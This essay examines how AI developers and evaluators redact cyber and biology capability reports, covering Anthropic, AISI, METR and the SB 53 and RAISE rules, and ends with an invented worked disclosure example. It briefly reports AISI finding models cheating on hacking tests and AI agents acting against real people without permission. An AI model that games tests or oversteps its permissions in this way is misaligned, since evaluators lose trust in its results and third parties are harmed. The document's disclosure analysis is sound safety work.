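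Her point about comparisons is right. Carlini and colleagues compared Mythos Preview only with Anthropic's earlier models. Claude Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in part of the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times when they repeated the experiment. They acknowledge in a footnote that the test left out some of the browser's defences. They also describe a 16-year-old flaw that had always been missed by fuzzers, programs that feed random data to software until it crashes. But one flaw doesn't show how the model compares with fuzzers overall. A fair comparison would give a fuzzer and the model the same programs and budget, then count the flaws each found, and publishing those counts would not help anyone carry out an attack.

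Anthropic had a partial answer on false positives. For the kind of flaw it concentrated on, a standard tool automatically confirms that a crash is real, and all 112 bugs that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox were genuine. The review of 198 reports measured whether contractors agreed with the model about severity, not the rate of false positives. By November, Anthropic had published a figure for that rate, which works out to 5.8% of the findings that outside firms had reviewed. Most of the flaws were still secret at the time, so secrecy was no reason to leave such a figure out.

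There was also more independent testing than Khlaaf suggested. According to its own summary, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model in April and found a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. That supports Anthropic's general claim about the model's ability but doesn't confirm the thousands of flaws.

Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* raises the problem that Anthropic finds the flaws, coordinates their disclosure and decides who may use the model, while none of its commitments are legally binding. Better statistics would not solve this problem. An outside body could take over at least one of those jobs, and Anthropic has suggested that an independent organisation might eventually run such work.

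### The simulated network

On 1 December 2026 AISI published tests of three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. The aim was to see whether a model could find its own way into a well-designed network with no deliberately planted route (AISI, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). The security company SpecterOps helped build the network, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design.

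| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 completed | None |
| Median time | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours | No successes |
| Median cost | $168 | $429 | No successes |

The times and costs come from *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). An unrelated technical fault stopped the missing run, according to *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (EconoTimes, 2026).

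Because AISI gave the number of runs, readers can work out how far to trust the result. Twelve successes in twelve independent attempts would happen about 28% of the time if the true success rate were 90%, but only about 5% of the time if it were 78%. The older model's failures also matter, because if it had succeeded every time too, the test would have shown only that the network was easy to break into.

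AISI spent much of its report on reasons to discount the result. It had switched off the models' safeguards. Nobody was defending the network, some Windows protections were off, and the software lacked the latest patches. A mistake in the set-up also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. Unlike most real companies, the simulated company had no cloud services. But AISI also noted that the models might have done better with a bigger budget or a human partner.

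The set-up mistake was probably the most awkward thing to admit, because it weakens a headline about a hardened network. Defenders also need this caveat most, because the result doesn't show that the models could have got in from the intended starting point.

AISI described the attack by the skills it required, such as protocol analysis and cryptography. This was enough detail to support the policy conclusion. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says the results show a rapid advance since April, and the National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to review their risk assessments.

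A careful red-team report can still lead to a misleading headline. The five hours in the headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, is about a third of the median time. Publishers of red-team reports can't prevent this, but they can put the typical time in the summary and label the fastest time as the fastest.

### The speed of AI research

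In November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a study of how much the company's AI research was speeding up.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. Readers therefore have a credible evaluator's conclusion but few ways to check it.

Anthropic's stated reason could be about safety or money. If fast progress in AI is dangerous, helping every laboratory go faster is a hazard. Anthropic would also lose its lead. Outsiders can't tell which concern decided the matter, and Anthropic's staff may not have needed to separate the two.

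Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without redactions for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR (2026) reviewed a later report on Claude Opus 4.6 and covered the redactions themselves. Outside review of this kind gives readers better evidence than the company's own assurance that the missing passages don't matter.

Such a reviewer is useful only if it is willing to disagree, and METR has been. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that one section of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the section relied on a staff survey whose size, questions and framing made it weak evidence. The public could not have found all of those faults. METR had read five passages that Anthropic cut from the published version and had received the survey questions in a non-public document, though it is hard to see how those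 questions could help an attacker.

Near the top of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers four companies, METR says that, except where noted, there was "no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions". Every redacted report should say whether the missing material mattered to its conclusions. METR's November readers needed to be told that it did.

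Anthropic could also have promised to release the October evidence after a year, or to explain then why it was still sensitive, because internal figures on research speed lose their value to competitors as methods change.

### What the law allows

Three sets of rules now deal with redactions in AI developers' safety documents:

| Rules | Status in early December 2026 | Permitted reasons for redacting |
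|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, national security, or compliance with other laws |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed, but takes effect on 1 January 2027 | They include trade secrets and public safety |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary; published in July 2025 | Protecting safeguards and sensitive commercial information |

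SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a powerful new model, a report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risks. A developer that redacts either document must say what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. The law covers documents that developers publish to comply with it, so it does not obviously apply to an outside evaluator's report or a blog post about software flaws.

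New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and later amendments brought it closer to California's law. Companies publishing a report this month don't have to follow the act yet, but those planning one for the spring will if it covers their models.

Companies can use the European code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter give the EU's AI Office a full report on each of their riskiest models. They also publish a summary if one is needed to assess or reduce the risks, and they may remove sensitive material from it. This arrangement resembles METR's reviews, with a regulator in place of the reviewer.

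All three allow commercial reasons as well as safety ones. A notice that says only "redacted as the law permits" therefore leaves a reader unable to tell a dangerous method from a trade secret. A developer can do better by labelling each redaction with its own reason:

- *Hazard.* The passage would help someone to cause harm.
- *The developer's own security.* The passage would help someone to break into its systems or avoid its monitoring.
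- *Trade secret.* The passage would help a competitor.
- *Privacy.* The passage identifies a victim, customer or member of staff.

This list leaves out embarrassment because none of the rules accepts it as a reason for withholding something. Outsiders suspect that motive most often, as Khlaaf did. A developer can test a doubtful passage by asking what it would help a competent attacker do sooner. If nobody can name anything, the passage isn't a hazard, and the developer should either restore it or give a different reason for withholding it.

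Some passages fit two labels, as the evidence in METR's assessment did. The developer should give both labels, because one may expire before the other. For example, a method of finding flaws might stop being a trade secret once competitors have it, while the flaws it found remain unpatched.

### Reporting tiers and STREAM

Reports on biology tests need extra care because the test itself can be hazardous. A list of questions about how to fix a failing laboratory procedure, with the correct answers, is partly an instruction manual. Publishing the questions also spoils the test, since later models may learn the answers in training.

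The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published preliminary reporting tiers for biology evaluations in 2025. The tiers are voluntary and are meant to match the amount of detail to the audience. In a hypothetical case, a developer might tell the public that a test had 100 questions on laboratory troubleshooting, that specialists scored 40% and that the model scored 55%. The developer could give a government institute the topics and the score on each, and show the questions to a few reviewers at its own offices.

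The public tier needs testing like any other redacted draft. A study AISI published in October 2026 examined whether coding agents can rebuild biological AI tools from limited published information, and what that means for schemes that restrict access to the original tools.

STREAM, short for *A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), lists what a report on a chemical or biological test should contain for an outsider to judge how rigorous the test was. Its topics include how the test relates to a real threat, how the testers built and scored it, how hard they tried to get the model's best performance, how the model and a comparison group performed, and how the results affected the developer's decisions. The team consulted 23 experts and provides a three-page template. STREAM is voluntary too, and it began with chemistry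 and biology, but most of its questions apply equally well to a report on hacking.

### What readers need and attackers don't

The details that let a reader judge a claim are mostly different from those that let an attacker repeat it:

| Detail | What to publish | What to withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Test design | The task, the starting access and what counted as success | The steps that worked |
| Sample | How many targets and attempts there were, and how the testers chose them | Which targets are still vulnerable |
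| Baseline | Results for an older model, an existing tool or a person | Usually nothing |
| Success rate | Successes, failures, false alarms and abandoned runs | Anything that links a success to an unpatched product |
| Cost | Typical and total time and money, including failures | Usually nothing |
| Safeguards | Whether the model's filters and the target's defences were on | Any way around them |
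| Checking | Who examined the results, and what they were allowed to see | Full logs of a successful attack |

Success rates can inform readers without revealing an attack, as Irregular's results for GPT-6 Astra show. Irregular compared the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% for Sol to 63% for Astra on challenges that Irregular had labelled easy, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top difficulty group. Astra improved greatly on Sol, but both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. The labels evidently don't match what is difficult for a model, so a model that fails a medium challenge won't necessarily fail a hard one.

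The reported cost of finding a flaw can mislead unless it includes the failed attempts. Carlini and colleagues found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD in a run that cost less than $50. They point out that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody knew beforehand which of about a thousand runs would succeed. The whole search cost almost $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. Publishing a low cost might encourage some attackers, but defenders also need the figure to judge how many people can afford the attack.

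A report that a model failed at a task should always state the limit on computing power, because AISI has found that raising this limit changes what a model appears able to do. AISI also reported in July that it had found cheating in all its tests of hacking ability, so a success rate means little unless somebody has checked how the model succeeded.

AISI has also disclosed a worse problem, in which AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission during a routine test. Testers should report any incident like this, whatever else they withhold, and tell the people affected first.

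A harmless detail can become revealing in a small sample. Reporting that three of the unpatched flaws are in email programs reveals little if the testers examined 50 email programs, but a lot if they examined only four. Totals across the whole sample are safer than breakdowns by product.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI laboratory tests a new model on 200 widely used programs, and the model finds 40 real flaws. Vendors have patched 30 of them by the time the laboratory publishes its report on 1 June 2027. The example is invented, but its proportions are realistic. In a similar Microsoft project, described in *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports*, Zhang (2026) counted 38 merged fixes for 59 reported bugs.

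The laboratory starts with the evidence that needs no secrecy:

- It made five attempts on each program, or 1,000 in all, with the model's safeguards off.
- The model reported 52 flaws. Outside reviewers confirmed 40 and rejected 12, a false-positive rate of 23%.
- The search cost $24,000, or $600 for each confirmed flaw.
- With the same budget, the previous model found seven of the flaws. A standard fuzzer found 11, plus four that the new model had missed.
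- The model wrote working exploits for 12 of the 40 flaws, on isolated machines with the usual defences on.

Readers can now judge the claim without knowing where a single flaw is. They can also see that the fuzzer is still worth running.

The laboratory then sorts the flaws by how well protected their users are. It gives vendors 60 days, the deadline that Arghire says Google Project Zero will adopt in February 2027, and gives users 30 days to install a patch.

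| Flaws | Published on 1 June | Committed to by hash | Shared privately | Released later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24, patched by 30 April | Product, severity, cause and a harmless test | Nothing | Any working exploit, with the vendor | Nothing more planned |
| 6, patched on 20 May | Product, affected versions, severity and where to get the patch | The full report on each flaw | The full report, with the vendor | Cause and test on 19 June |
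| 9, reported on 3 May and unpatched | The total, and how many are critical | The full report on each flaw | The full report, with the vendor | Product and any workaround when a patch appears, or by 2 July; cause and test 30 days after the patch, or by 1 August |
| 1, in a hospital pump whose maker has closed | Model, severity and advice to disconnect it from the network | The full report | The full report, with the national cyber agency; the advice, with known owners in May | Review on 1 June 2028 |

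The first two groups differ only in how long users have had to install the patch. The laboratory keeps the working exploits private even for the 24 older flaws, because some users will not have updated and defenders can check their systems with a harmless test instead. It accepts that a capable attacker can probably rebuild those exploits from the patches.

If the laboratory named the products with the nine unpatched flaws on 1 June, attackers would start searching for the flaws before users could do anything. The dates in July and August keep the vendors under pressure. If a vendor needs longer and is clearly making progress, the laboratory can grant an extension and announce it.

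The pump needs the opposite treatment. No patch is coming, so hospitals can protect themselves only by taking the pumps off their networks, and to do that they need to know which model is affected. Naming the model therefore shortens the time the pumps are exposed, while publishing the method would help only attackers. The laboratory asked the agency to contact the owners first, so most of them could act before the public announcement. The agency also holds the full report in case the laboratory closes too.

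Before publishing, the laboratory gives the draft to a strong model that has not seen the findings and asks it to name the nine unpatched products. The model identifies two, both from developers the acknowledgements thanked for their quick replies. The laboratory moves the thanks to the August update, removes a chart that sorted the flaws by type of product, and repeats the test in fresh sessions until it is satisfied with the results.

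It also cuts some material that has nothing to do with the flaws. Three pages describe the software that runs the model's searches, and one paragraph describes how the laboratory watches its own agents. An outside testing institute reads the complete version, including these passages. The laboratory then writes its redaction notice and puts it on the first page:

> **Redaction notice, 1 June 2027.** The laboratory has removed four things from the public version. The first is the full reports on 16 flaws, withheld because they are hazardous. Six of these flaws have patches that users are still installing, nine have no patch, and one will never have a patch. The appendix gives a hash and a release or review date for each report. The second is working exploits for 12 flaws, also withheld because they are hazardous. The affected vendors have the exploits for their own products, except for the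 pump, whose maker has closed. The laboratory does not plan to publish these exploits. The third is three pages on the software that runs the searches, withheld as a trade secret because they would help competitors. They contain no details of any flaw, and the laboratory will review this decision on 1 June 2028. The fourth is one paragraph on internal monitoring, withheld for the laboratory's own security. An outside institute chose which findings to check and read all the removed material. It agrees that the missing material does not change the success rate, the costs or the conclusions. It thinks the laboratory could safely publish two of the three pages on the search software, but the laboratory disagrees because those pages describe a product it intends to sell. The laboratory will keep the complete version for at least five years. It will publish sooner if details of a flaw leak or attacks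 on it begin, and will record every change to this notice.

The disagreement over item 3 is worth printing because it shows readers that the institute was free to object, and that keeping that item secret protects the laboratory's income rather than the public.

The laboratory will need to keep the notice up to date after publication. Suppose another researcher finds one of the nine flaws and posts the method on 10 June. The laboratory should name the product and publish any workaround the same day, open that report's hash, and change the count in item 1 from 16 to 15. The other eight flaws keep their original dates.
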